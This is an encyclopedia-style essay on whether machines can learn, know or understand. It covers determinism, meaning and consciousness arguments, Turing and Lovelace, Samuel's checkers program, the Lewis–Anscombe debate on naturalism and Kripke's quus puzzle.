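# Can machines learn or know things? The dispute over determinism, consciousness and machine understanding

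## What the dispute is about

Whether a machine can learn or know anything is a question in the philosophy of mind and in epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Engineers routinely speak of "machine learning", and people who use chatbots casually say that the program knows French. Some philosophers and scientists hold that such talk is figurative. In their view, a computer transforms symbols as its makers arranged, and nothing in it learns or knows. Their opponents often accept the facts about computers that the sceptics cite, but deny that those facts rule out learning or knowledge.

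Descartes thought it inconceivable that a machine could arrange words to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it. Millière and Buckner (2026) observe in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, appear to do this. The argument has therefore shifted from what machines can say to what understanding or consciousness, if any, lies behind their answers.

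### Three routes to one conclusion

One sceptical argument starts from determinism. A system is deterministic if its state at one time, together with its inputs and the laws or rules it follows, fixes every later state. Sceptics who make this argument hold that when a program, its data and its prior state fix what a machine does, the machine is only carrying out an arrangement, so it is neither learning nor knowing. *In folly ripe. In reason rotten. Putting machine theology to rest* (2017), an essay on the difference between living things and machines, quotes an older version of this idea, that a machine was "contrived to do a certain thing, and it can do nothing else".

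Sceptics who argue from meaning grant that a computer handles words and numbers, but say that these symbols mean nothing to the computer. Millière and Buckner compare a system trained only on text to someone who tries to learn a language from its dictionary alone. Each word leads only to other words, never to the things they stand for. The most famous argument of this kind is John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who follows rules for characters he cannot read.

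The argument from consciousness is that only a conscious subject can know anything, and machines are not conscious, so they cannot know anything. The neurosurgeon Michael Egnor makes a similar claim, that only things with minds learn. *Machine Consciousness as Pseudoscience* (2024) argues that machines are not conscious because an algorithm is a finite set of deterministic rules, and no such set accounts for a subject who witnesses experiences. The paper adds that speculation about conscious machines cannot be falsified because nobody can measure consciousness. But without a measurement, arguably nobody can check the claim that machines lack consciousness either.

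Writers often combine several arguments. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, argue that machines are logic systems, that a machine can emulate only what mathematics can model, and that mathematics can model neither will nor consciousness. They conclude that machines will never understand anything. Their argument needs both the claim that machines lack consciousness and the claim that understanding requires it, so a reader who doubts the conclusion has to work out which claim to test.

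The routes are independent. A sceptic who relies only on determinism may have the facts wrong. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains that an LLM returns a probability for every possible next piece of text, and a separate procedure then picks one, often with an element of chance. But chance does little to show that machines can learn, since picking at random is no closer to learning than following rules is. The more serious reply is that human brains may be deterministic too, yet people learn. Even if that reply succeeds, the machine's symbols could still mean nothing to it, and it could still feel nothing.

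Meaning and consciousness can also occur without each other. A singer who has memorised an aria by ear in a language she does not speak is fully conscious, but the words mean nothing to her. Proof that a machine was conscious would therefore leave the meaning route open. Conversely, a man in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, and his belief is still about Paris. So someone could accept that a machine's inner states are about the world while denying that it feels anything. A defender of the consciousness route will answer that the sleeper can wake up. But if knowledge does not require felt experience, the consciousness route fails even if no machine feels anything.

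### Learning, knowledge and luck

"Learning" has a thin sense and a thick one. In the thin sense, a system learns if exposure to data changes it so that it does a task better, above all on cases that were not in the data, an ability engineers call generalisation. In the thick sense, learning is a way of coming to know. *A Theory of Machine Learning* (2024) adopts the thick sense and defines machine learning as the acquisition of knowledge by a computational method. A machine that cannot know anything therefore cannot learn in the thick sense, though it might still learn a great deal in the thin one. Some disputes about whether machines learn are about which sense to use.

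On the traditional analysis, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she has justification for believing it. True belief alone is not enough, because a lucky guess can be true. Correct output is not enough either. A program that prints "Paris" in reply to every question gets the capital of France right, but nobody would say it knows geography.

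Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that a justified belief can be true by luck. In his example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and, unknown to him, he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good evidence for it, but it is not knowledge, because his own coins make it true and he based it on counting Jones's.

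According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, philosophers have reached no general agreement on how to repair the analysis, and some doubt that knowledge has an analysis at all. Knowledge still requires at least a true belief that is not true by luck, but what else it requires is disputed. Even this minimum matters for machines, because it makes how a machine reached its answer relevant, not just whether the answer is correct.

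### Understanding and aboutness

Understanding is harder to define. Roughly, it is a grasp of meanings or of how things relate to each other. A student may know that each line of a proof is correct but not see why the proof works. Part of the dispute is whether she lacks an ability (such as adapting the proof to a new problem), an inner model of the subject, or the experience of it making sense. A machine might have one of these without the others.

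Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for the property of being about something, as a belief can be about Paris or a fear about tomorrow's exam. The term has nothing to do with doing things on purpose. The written word "Paris" is about the city only because people interpret it that way, and philosophers call this derived intentionality. A traveller's belief about Paris seems to need no interpreter, so its intentionality is called original.

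The meaning route concerns original intentionality. Readers find an LLM's sentences meaningful, but this doesn't show that the LLM has original intentionality, because readers also find printed words meaningful. Millière and Buckner report the philosopher Emma Borg's view that an LLM's output inherits real meaning from the community whose words it reuses, but that the LLM lacks the original intentionality that agency or conscious understanding would require. A sceptic can accept this view, so answering the sceptic requires an account of how any physical system, including a brain, comes to have states that are about something in their own right. Many philosophers base such an account on representation. A representation is an inner state that carries information about something, that the system uses because it carries that information, and that can be wrong.

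### Two senses of consciousness, and functionalism

The word "consciousness" is ambiguous, which matters for the consciousness route. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, distinguishes two concepts that people conflate. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like to be in a state such as tasting coffee or having a headache. Block admits that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to examples. A state has access consciousness if its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech.

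Block illustrates the gap between experience and access with the example of someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. In Block's view, she experienced the noise all along but gained access to that experience only at noon. He also imagines the opposite case, a robot that computes exactly as a person does but has no experience. He thinks such a robot is conceivable but concedes that the idea is very controversial.

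A sceptic who argues from consciousness therefore has to say which kind of consciousness knowledge requires. Anneborg (2020), in *Computing Machinery and Knowledge*, shows how easily the two kinds blend. He grants that a self-driving car has a reliable competence, and with it basic, first-order knowledge. But the car cannot reflect on whether its competence is good enough for the current conditions, and he suggests that this is because it lacks consciousness. A failure to reflect is first a failure of access, though, and showing that only felt experience could fix it would take a further argument. Anneborg also allows that perhaps the reflective part is wisdom and the first-order part is all there is to knowledge.

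Many replies to the sceptics rely on functionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes this as the doctrine that a state is a pain or a belief because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. In a deliberately simple version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce worry, wincing and a wish to be rid of it. On this view, an android would be in pain if one of its silicon states played that role. Early functionalists described the mind using a machine's table of rules, which lists the next state and the output for each state and input, though most preferred a version in which the rules fix only probabilities.

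According to functionalism, being made of silicon does not prevent a machine from having a mind. This does not show that any actual machine has one, because the machine must still have the right organisation. It is also possible to accept functionalism about only some aspects of the mind. Block treats access consciousness as functional but rejects functionalism about experience, so on his view a machine might have access consciousness without experience.

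### How a network learns from data

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights. For a network with only one weight, the training procedure can be written in a few lines.

Let the model be y = w × x, and let the training data be a single example: for x = 2 the correct y is 6. The weight w starts at 1, so the model's output is 2, which is 4 too low. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the square of the error, in this case 16. Calculus gives the slope of the loss, that is, how fast it changes as w changes:

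slope = 2 × (w × x − y) × x = 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16

The minus sign means that a larger w would bring a smaller loss. The training procedure multiplies the slope by a step size, 0.1, and subtracts the result from the weight:

new w = 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6

With w = 2.6, the output for x = 2 is 5.2, the slope is −3.2, and the next weight is 2.92. The next two weights are 2.984 and 2.9968, since each step removes four-fifths of the remaining distance to 3. For x = 5, which was not in the data, the output is now about 15.

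Nobody entered the 3 directly, but the starting weight, the example and the updating rule determined every number in the sequence. A sceptic who argues from determinism sees a calculation done in steps, while an opponent sees a very small case of learning. The example also shows how much the builder contributes. The model gives 15 for x = 5 because someone decided beforehand that it should multiply. The rule y = x + 4 fits the one data point equally well but gives 9.

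### How developers train a language model

An LLM learns the same way on a far larger scale. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an earlier survey by Millière and Buckner, puts the number of weights at between ten billion and a trillion. The weights start at random values. The training data is text, often trillions of words, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. For example, it should learn to give "be" a high probability after "To be or not to". The training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next token, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this billions of times.

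The resulting model continues text well but follows instructions badly, so developers train it further on examples of good replies to requests. Often, people then rank alternative replies, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and its scores guide further training. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a more recent addition, training that makes a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Lin stresses that this later training changes the same weights that hold what the model acquired from text, rather than adding a separate filter. The weights stay fixed once training ends, even when a model picks up a new task from examples in a conversation. Whether that counts as learning depends, again, on the sense of the word.

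Many people conclude from this history that an LLM only predicts words and so cannot reason or understand. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it. It overlooks the later training, which has aims other than predicting text, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber make the second point in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) with an analogy to natural selection. Selection favours traits that help organisms leave descendants, but that does not explain how an eye works.

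In their 2024 survey, Millière and Buckner had defined the fallacy more broadly, as any argument that a system lacks a mental capacity because it can be described as mere statistics or mere arithmetic. A piano is a set of hammers striking strings, but it still produces harmony, just as a brain made of firing neurons still thinks. Such a description rules out a capacity only if someone also shows that a system of that kind could not have it.

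Naming the fallacy does not show that LLMs understand anything. A model's training objective is still evidence about whether it understands, and sometimes it is evidence that it doesn't. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) traces certain failures of language models to next-token prediction itself rather than to the network's architecture. The paper also notes that a model can be better than people at guessing the next word and still be poor at planning.

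## The Analytical Engine: can a machine that only follows instructions learn?

Sceptics who argue from determinism often cite a remark about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that nobody finished building. Charles Babbage, professor of mathematics at Cambridge from 1828 to 1839, planned the machine and lectured on it in Turin in 1840. Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer, published an account of the lectures in French. Ada Lovelace translated the account into English in 1843 and, working closely with Babbage, added long notes of her own.

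### What Lovelace wrote

Babbage's earlier design, the Difference Engine, could only add. Repeated addition is enough to fill in many mathematical tables, but only after a person has worked out the opening figures. The Analytical Engine, as Lovelace explains in *Notes by the Translator*, would also subtract, multiply and divide, in any order the user set with punched cards. Babbage borrowed the cards from the Jacquard loom, where they control the pattern in the cloth. The engine could back up and reuse cards. To eliminate nine unknowns from ten equations, for example, it would repeat the same three operations 330 times, using only three cards. It could also switch to a different process when a specified condition arose. Lovelace thought it might compose music, if someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in a form it could work on.

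Lovelace then warned readers against exaggerating the engine's powers. She wrote that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", though it can carry out any task that people know how to order. It could follow mathematical analysis but not anticipate any new truth.

A person who orders a calculation has to know the steps but not the result, and Lovelace thought most of the engine's value might lie in this. One of her examples was a set of about 295 numbers that describe irregularities in the Moon's motion. Astronomers had published several calculations of these numbers, which agreed exactly on only 101 and disagreed about whether 14 were positive or negative. Lovelace expected the engine to eliminate errors in the working. It would then have printed correct values that no astronomer could be sure of, even though it only followed instructions.

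### Originating, surprising and learning

People who quote Lovelace often confuse three claims: that a machine originates nothing, that it can never surprise us, and that it cannot learn. Lovelace made only the first. She came close to contradicting the second when she suggested that people might invent mathematical laws arbitrarily, set the engine to work on them, and get results "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she doubted that this would be more than a philosophical amusement.

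Lovelace's remark does not mention learning or rule it out. If an engineer knows how to order a machine to revise its own settings in light of its results, then revising them is something the machine can do on orders. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced the imitation game, the mathematician Alan Turing quotes the physicist Douglas Hartree, who wrote that Lovelace's statement did not exclude electronic equipment that would learn. Turing agreed, and pointed out that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could mimic any machine that moves in steps between definite states. So if any such machine can learn, Babbage's could have learned too. Turing thought this had probably not occurred to either Babbage or Lovelace.

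Turing answered the claim that machines can never surprise us by saying that they often surprised him, mostly because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He expected critics to credit these surprises to a creative act in his own mind. He replied that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act.

This reply is sound but proves rather little, because surprise depends on what the observer failed to work out. A shopper who has added up her basket wrongly is surprised by the total on the till, but the till has not originated anything. Turing's explanation of why people expect no surprises from machines is more useful. He wrote that they wrongly assume a mind which has a fact also has all its consequences at once, which would mean that working them out adds nothing. People who know the rules of chess can still lose because they have not worked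 out everything that follows from those rules. Turing had a short program running on the computer at Manchester that followed fixed rules and answered any sixteen-figure number with another number. He defied anyone to predict from its answers what it would do with a number they had not yet tried.

### The child machine

Turing took up the claim about learning at the end of his paper, where he asked how anyone could write a program that could pass for a human adult in conversation. He estimated that about sixty people programming at his own rate would need fifty years. He proposed writing a program for a child's mind instead and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and plenty of blank pages.

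Part of the education would use rewards and punishments. The builder would design the machine to be less likely to repeat whatever it did just before a punishment signal, and more likely to repeat whatever it did just before a reward. Turing noted that rewards and punishments defined this way do not require the machine to feel anything. He had built one such child machine and taught it a few things, though he did not consider the experiment a real success.

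Turing saw that a learning machine might look like a contradiction. A machine's rules should describe how it will react whatever happens to it, so it seems that they cannot change. He answered that the rules governing how the machine changes stay fixed, while learning alters other rules that are more limited and temporary. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, under which Congress can pass and repeal ordinary laws. In the one-weight example, likewise, the updating rule stayed the same while the weight changed. Turing added that the teacher of such a machine will often have little idea of what is going on inside it, which makes it odd to say that the machine does only what its teacher knows how to order.

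Turing had already described machines that start with almost no organisation in *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory that was first published twenty years later. He called them unorganised machines. The simplest, the A-type, is a randomly connected network of units. Each unit takes two signals, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 only if both are 1. In a B-type machine, as *Unorganized machines and the brain* explains, three more units interrupt every connection. The values stored in these units affect how the connection behaves, so they work as a kind of memory, and a trainer can use them to reshape the network. Turing suggested that the infant cortex is an unorganised machine. According to the abstract of *Intelligent Machinery*, in one case he continued the training until the machine's organisation resembled that of the ACE, the computer he had designed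 for the laboratory.

### Samuel's checkers player

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, ran the first well-documented test of a learning program. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) set out to make a computer behave in a way that people would call learning if a human or an animal did it.

The program chose its moves by looking ahead. It listed its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies and so on, usually for at least three moves, and gave each resulting position a score. It then worked backwards, assuming it would pick the branch with the highest score and its opponent would pick the one with the lowest. The score was a sum of terms. Each term measured a feature of the board, such as how freely the pieces could move, and had a coefficient that set how much that feature counted.

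Learning meant finding better coefficients, but the program had no outside source to check its scores against. Samuel's solution used the fact that looking ahead makes flaws in the scoring matter less. Suppose the program scores a position at 10 and, one move later, a search several moves deep gives the new position 18. The earlier score was probably too low, so the terms that had raised it should have more weight and those that had lowered it should have less. The program kept a running record of how well each term agreed with such corrections and used that record to reset the coefficients. It had 38 terms to choose from but used only 16 at a time. When a term had come last in the record eight times, the program moved it to the end of the reserve list and brought in another.

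For practice, the program played against itself as two players, which Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its scoring after every move, while Beta kept the same scoring for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's scoring. If Alpha lost three times, the program treated Alpha's scoring as a dead end and set its most important coefficient to zero to get out of it.

Samuel started one test with an arbitrary choice of terms, all with equal weight. Alpha won three of the first seven games against Beta and lost four, and the play was extremely poor. It won six of the next seven but still played rather badly. During the third set of seven, some fairly good amateurs played the program and found it "tricky but beatable". By the end of the 28 games, people were describing it as "a better-than-average player". Alpha lost five of the last seven games, but its results are weaker evidence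 than these informal verdicts because Beta kept inheriting Alpha's improvements.

The program learned unevenly, and after 28 games it had still not learned to win with two kings against one king in a double corner. Samuel nevertheless concluded that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of play, to beat the person who wrote its program. His 1967 follow-up, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported a much stronger program that was "still unable to outplay checker masters". According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, his work left the public with the false impression that checkers was a solved game, and researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years.

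In the thin sense, Samuel's program learned. Practice changed it, and it then played better in games it had not played before. Samuel did not think this gave it any kind of mind. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, rejected the common claim that machines cannot be original. Samuel replied in *Science* that September. A machine "does not possess a will", he wrote, and "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified.

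### Seeds, samples and the digits of pi

Samuel's description of his learning procedure includes no random step. He varied the early games by having Beta play the seven possible opening moves in turn. Modern training uses random numbers, for example to set the starting weights and shuffle the data. But these numbers usually come from a formula that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. If a developer fixes the seed, the data and the software, and the hardware performs its arithmetic in the same order, each training run produces exactly the same weights.

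The condition about hardware matters in practice because the chips that train large networks do many sums at once and may not add the results in the same order each time. Computers round their numbers, so the order can change the total. In the arithmetic that most programs use, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 if the machine starts with 0.1 and 0.2, but 0.6 if it starts with 0.2 and 0.3. Over a long training run, such differences can grow until two runs end with noticeably different weights. It would be strange to say that the model learned only in the runs where the rounding varied.

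A trained chatbot normally chooses its words partly by chance. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 97 per cent, and sampling will then pick it about 97 times in 100. A developer can switch sampling off so that the program always takes the most probable token. The output becomes more repetitive, but the weights and whatever the model acquired in training stay the same. An untrained network, which still has its random starting weights, produces gibberish with or without sampling.

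The same holds for chance during training. If the starting weight in the one-weight example had been chosen by rolling a die, it would still have ended up close to 3. Turing recommended a random element in learning machines, but only because it can make a search easier. He gave the example of looking for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Someone who starts at 51 and counts upwards reaches the answer, 81, on the thirty-first try. Someone who guesses at random may take more or fewer tries, but will find the same number.

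Turing also pointed out that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine that bases its choices on the digits of pi looks much the same. Two copies of a program that learns a game, one using a die and the other using pi, could improve at the same rate and end up playing equally well. Anyone who thinks that determinism rules out learning has to say either that only the copy with the die has learned or that neither has. If neither has, determinism cannot be the reason, because the copy with the die isn't deterministic.

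Some sceptics will answer that they never expected randomness to help. They will say, with Samuel, that a machine lacks a will, which is neither a fixed rule nor an accident. They may be right, but they then need to show that learning requires a will. Much human learning does not seem to require one, since children pick up the local accent without deciding to.

### Who gets the credit

The objection can survive without determinism if it is about who deserves credit for the learning. Samuel wrote the rules for adjusting the coefficients, drew up the list of terms, and told the program that having more pieces than the opponent is good. If he had reversed the sign of the piece count, the program would have learned to play give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. Without the piece count, it might have settled on a term that counted the squares on the board. That score never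 changes, so it would always agree with the result of looking ahead, but it would be useless for choosing a move. People deserve even more credit for what a language model learns, because they wrote much of the text it trains on. On this view, the learning belongs to the programmer or to the people who wrote the training data, and the machine only passes it on. An essay in The American Scholar makes this argument under a heading that uses Lovelace's phrase, and says that the computer "preserves our thoughts in executable form".

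For Samuel's program, though, it is hard to say whose thoughts the coefficients were. Samuel did not know the right values, or even which terms should count for a player and which against. He refused to give the program standard openings or other human advice on how to play, and it practised against itself. He had found some of the terms more or less by accident, and they had nothing to do with the usual lore of checkers. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) described a computer's conclusions as the logical consequences of its program and data, and the finished coefficients did follow in this way from what Samuel had put in. But a theorem also follows from its axioms, and a person can know the axioms for years without knowing the theorem.

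The complaint fits a language model better, since people already knew much of what it can repeat. But it would also fit most pupils. A girl who is taught at school that the Earth goes round the Sun has learned it, even though she did not discover it and deserves none of the credit that Copernicus does. Turing made a similar point about originality when he asked who can be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

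A critic can reply that the girl understands the lesson, which no machine does. That may be true, but it is the argument from meaning and must be defended separately from the question of credit. Samuel saw another way to distinguish pupils from machines. He wrote that anyone who disagreed with him about machines would have to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's. He evidently expected his readers to reject both. Many philosophers and scientists, however, think that everything in a human brain has a physical cause, and do not conclude that people know nothing.

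## Lewis against Anscombe: can a belief produced by physical causes be knowledge?

C. S. Lewis thought that anyone who traces every human thought to physical causes ought to conclude that people know nothing. Lewis taught English literature at Oxford and wrote popular defences of Christianity. In *Miracles* (1947), he argued against naturalism, the view that nature is one interlocked system and that nothing exists outside it. He claimed in the third chapter that naturalists refute themselves, since on their view nobody ever believes anything because of an argument. On 2 February 1948, the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe read a paper criticising the chapter to Oxford's Socratic Club, whose president was Lewis.

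Lewis and Anscombe were arguing about people, not machines. But sceptics who say that a computer cannot know anything because physical causes fix what it does rely on much the same principle as Lewis did. If a complete physical explanation of a belief leaves no room for reasons, that is true for brains as well as computers.

### The rule about causes

In his 1947 chapter, Lewis wrote that no thought is valid "if it can be fully explained as the result of ...". Anscombe quotes this rule in her paper, reprinted in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind* (1981). Lewis thought that everyone already applies it. For example, nobody goes to look when a man with delirium tremens reports that the house is full of rats and snakes.

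Lewis also described two explanations of why a man thinks a dog is dangerous. In one, the man has often seen the dog muzzled and has noticed that messengers avoid the house. In the other, he has feared black dogs since one bit him in childhood, and this dog is black. Both explain his belief, but only the first gives anyone else a reason to share it. Lewis argued that if naturalism is true, every belief has a complete explanation in natural causes, so every belief, including the belief in naturalism, is like the one that came from the childhood bite. He quoted the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who wrote that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determine his mental processes, "I have no reason to suppose that my beliefs are true".

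### Causes and grounds

Anscombe argued that Lewis had not refuted naturalism, though she said that she saw no sufficient reason to hold it. He had used "irrational" for two different kinds of cause. Prejudice, passion and self-interest are irrational causes of belief, while a process in the nervous system is merely non-rational, as the weather is. People discount what a man with delirium tremens reports because they have found that men in his condition see things that are not there, but nobody has found that beliefs caused by processes in the brain are usually false.

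Anscombe then argued that a physiologist who traced every step from a scientist's brain to her spoken conclusion would be treating the conclusion as an event, and would not use the words "valid" or "true" in the account. Lewis inferred that the conclusion was no better than the ravings of a man with a piece of bone pressing on his brain. Anscombe replied that this does not follow, because we judge whether the conclusion is rational by checking whether the scientist's argument supports it. We can do this even when we don't know who wrote an argument or how it was produced.

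Anscombe stated Lewis's answer for him. The person has to believe the conclusion because of the argument, so the argument's validity is not enough. If physical causes are already sufficient to produce the belief, the argument seems to have played no part. On Lewis's behalf, she compared this to someone claiming to have killed a man by an act of will, when it turns out that an enemy had shot the man through the heart. The claim fails because the bullet completely explains the death.

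Anscombe replied that Lewis assumed a belief could have only one explanation, so that a physical account would leave no room for another. An explanation is complete only as an answer to a particular kind of question. If someone asks Anscombe why she half-turned towards the door, she may answer that she thought she saw a friend coming in. A physiologist could also explain the turn by describing her nerves and muscles, and the two answers would not compete. Similarly, a person who gives grounds for a belief is not proposing a cause that competes with the events in her brain. Anscombe concluded that if a man has good reasons for thinking something, and they are genuinely his reasons, then his thought is rational, whatever anyone says about its causes.

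The word "genuinely" matters because a person can have good grounds for a belief without holding it because of them. A father may believe that his daughter is the best violinist in the school, and may be able to cite her examination marks, yet he would believe it just as firmly if her marks were poor. An impartial judge who relies on the marks seems to differ from him in what produces the belief. Anscombe denied that "because" has its scientific sense here, since people do not discover their own reasons by observing regularities. But her argument concerns how people find out their reasons, and it leaves open what makes one of them the reason for which someone believes.

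### What Lewis changed

Accounts of the evening differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* notes that some acquaintances described Lewis as crushed, while Anscombe remembered a sober discussion of definite criticisms. In a note printed with her paper, Lewis conceded that "valid" had been a bad word for what he meant. According to *What Lewis really did to Miracles* (Smilde, 2011), Lewis replaced the last ten paragraphs of the chapter with twenty-five new ones for the 1960 paperback and removed the word "irrational" from the chapter.

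The new version, *The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism*, begins its argument with two uses of "because". Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday. Grandfather must be ill today because he hasn't got up yet, and he always rises early when he is well. The first "because" gives a cause of the illness, and the second gives a ground for believing that he is ill. Lewis argued that a belief reached by reasoning needs both, since without a ground it could be true only by luck, and without a cause it would not occur. This raises the question of how a ground, which is a logical relation, can influence whether a belief occurs.

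Lewis answered that one thought can cause another when the thinker sees that the first is a ground for the second. Being a ground is not enough, since people who think "this is glass" do not go on to think everything that follows from it. Lewis held that seeing the connection is an act of knowing, and that such an act must be determined solely by what is known. He compared it to hearing. If a bad cold fully explains the ringing in someone's ears, that person is not hearing anything. Likewise, Lewis thought, if something other than the truth fully explains a thought, the thought is not knowledge.

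Lewis did not think that evolution could supply this kind of seeing. Natural selection improves an animal's responses, but a better response to light is not knowledge of light, which people gained through experiment and inference. He did not think habit could supply it either. A man who has often found fire where he saw smoke will come to expect fire, just as people who had seen only white swans expected every swan to be white. A naturalist may say that our habits of inference are useful and therefore reach the truth. Lewis objected that this argument is itself an inference, and the naturalist had put inference in doubt.

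Anscombe thought the revised chapter much better than the original. In 1981 she wrote that her criticisms had been just, but that she had not recognized how deep the problem was when she made them. She also thought Lewis had failed to explore the idea of an act of knowing determined solely by what is known, on which his whole revised argument depended. She said "we haven't yet an answer" to the question of what connects grounds with the actual occurrence of a belief.

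That question is the part of Lewis's argument that still stands. His 1947 rule fails because a physical cause does not count against a belief unless causes of that kind usually mislead people. Smilde, drawing on the philosopher Victor Reppert, describes the revision as a move from threatening naturalists with scepticism to demanding that they explain how reasoning is possible. The lecture notes *Lewis on Naturalism* state the demand as a premise: if having or lacking rational grounds makes no causal difference to what we infer, our inferences are not in general reasonable. This premise seems right, but Lewis also needed the claim that grounds could make no such difference in a purely physical world, and a simple machine is enough to cast doubt on that claim.

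### An adding machine

Imagine an adding machine with one wheel, numbered from 0 to 9. Pressing the 2 key turns the wheel two places. Someone sets the wheel to 0 and presses 2 twice, and the machine shows 4. A mechanic could explain every movement by the shapes of the parts and the forces on them, without using arithmetic. Given those parts and those key presses, the machine had to show 4.

A broken machine whose wheel has rusted in place at 4 also gives the right answer for 2 + 2, and its display has just as complete a physical explanation. But it would have shown 4 whatever keys anyone pressed, while the working machine would have shown 5 for 2 + 3. Lewis observed that people who explain an opinion by its causes usually imply that it would have arisen whether or not it had grounds. This is true of the broken machine's answer but not of the working machine's, although physics determines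 both.

The working machine also suggests how a logical relation can matter in a physical process without itself moving any parts. A wheel turned two places and then two more has moved four places, so its turns combine as small numbers do, and the designer chose the mechanism for that reason. The machine shows 4 because its gears moved in a certain way, and it has gears that move that way because 4 is the sum. Both explanations are correct, and neither makes the other unnecessary.

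*C.S. Lewis's Argument against Naturalism, part 7* (2013), a blog post in a series on the argument, raises computers as an objection because they run entirely on cause and effect but still get the right answers. Lewis's defenders can reply that a computer's workings match arithmetic because the person who designed it saw that the arithmetic was right. The machine's reliability then depends on an act of insight, which is what naturalists have to explain.

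This is a fair description of the adding machine, but a match between causes and grounds doesn't always need a designer who knows the answer. Samuel did not know the best coefficients for his checkers program, yet practice improved them. Natural selection can also produce such a match. Suppose three wolves go into a thicket and two come out. A deer whose brain keeps an accurate count will stay away, and a deer that loses count may not live to have offspring. Here the useful response and the correct subtraction coincide, so selection for one is selection for the other. Lewis's argument is stronger for beliefs about the ultimate nature of reality, such as naturalism, because it is much less obvious that selection would favour true beliefs of that kind.

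Lewis was also right that nobody can use reasoning to prove to a doubter that reasoning works, but everyone faces this difficulty. He himself wrote that reason is our starting point and that we can neither attack nor defend it. A naturalist can start from the same place, assume that people often reason well, and then ask how creatures made of matter do so.

None of this shows that the adding machine knows that 2 + 2 = 4. It has no view on the matter, and it doesn't see that the answer follows, as a child might after laying out two pairs of buttons and counting them. Someone who thinks knowledge requires this kind of insight will say that the machine doesn't know the sum. But that objection depends on the machine's lack of insight, not on the fact that its gears determine its output.

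### Plus and quus

One can also doubt that the machine is adding at all. In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke invented a function called "quus". It gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. So 68 quus 57 is 5, rather than 125.

A woman who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. Her past sums fit both addition and quus, a function that gives the same answers as addition unless either number is 57 or more, when it gives 5. Kripke's sceptic asks how she knows that she meant addition by "plus" all along. Perhaps she meant quus, and should have said 5. She may reply that she always meant counting two heaps together. But her past counting also fits a rule on which two heaps together come to 5 if either has 57 or more items, so the sceptic can ask how she knows she didn't mean that by "counting".

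In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, James Ross (1992) turned the puzzle into an argument that some thinking is not just a physical process. He held that some human thinking has one definite form. When we square a number, we are squaring it, not doing something that merely agrees with squaring in the cases so far. He argued that no physical process is definite in that way, because any series of physical events, however long, fits many incompatible functions equally well. *From James Ross's Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (2023), a blog post that reproduces the central passage, includes his further claim that functions among physical states are not definite enough either. If that is correct, functionalism fails as an account of such thinking.

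The one-wheel machine shows why the point about physical processes is hard to dismiss. If someone presses 7 and then 5, the wheel passes 9 and stops at 2. This could be an adding machine that has run out of room, or a machine that correctly computes a different function, in which 7 and 5 make 2, as on a clock with ten hours. The wheel and gears are the same either way. Adding seven more wheels would only move the problem to sums above 99,999,999. We can't solve it by saying that the machine would keep adding correctly if it were larger and never wore out. An enlarged machine could continue the pattern in many ways, and we already have to know what the machine is for to say which enlargement counts as the same machine working properly.

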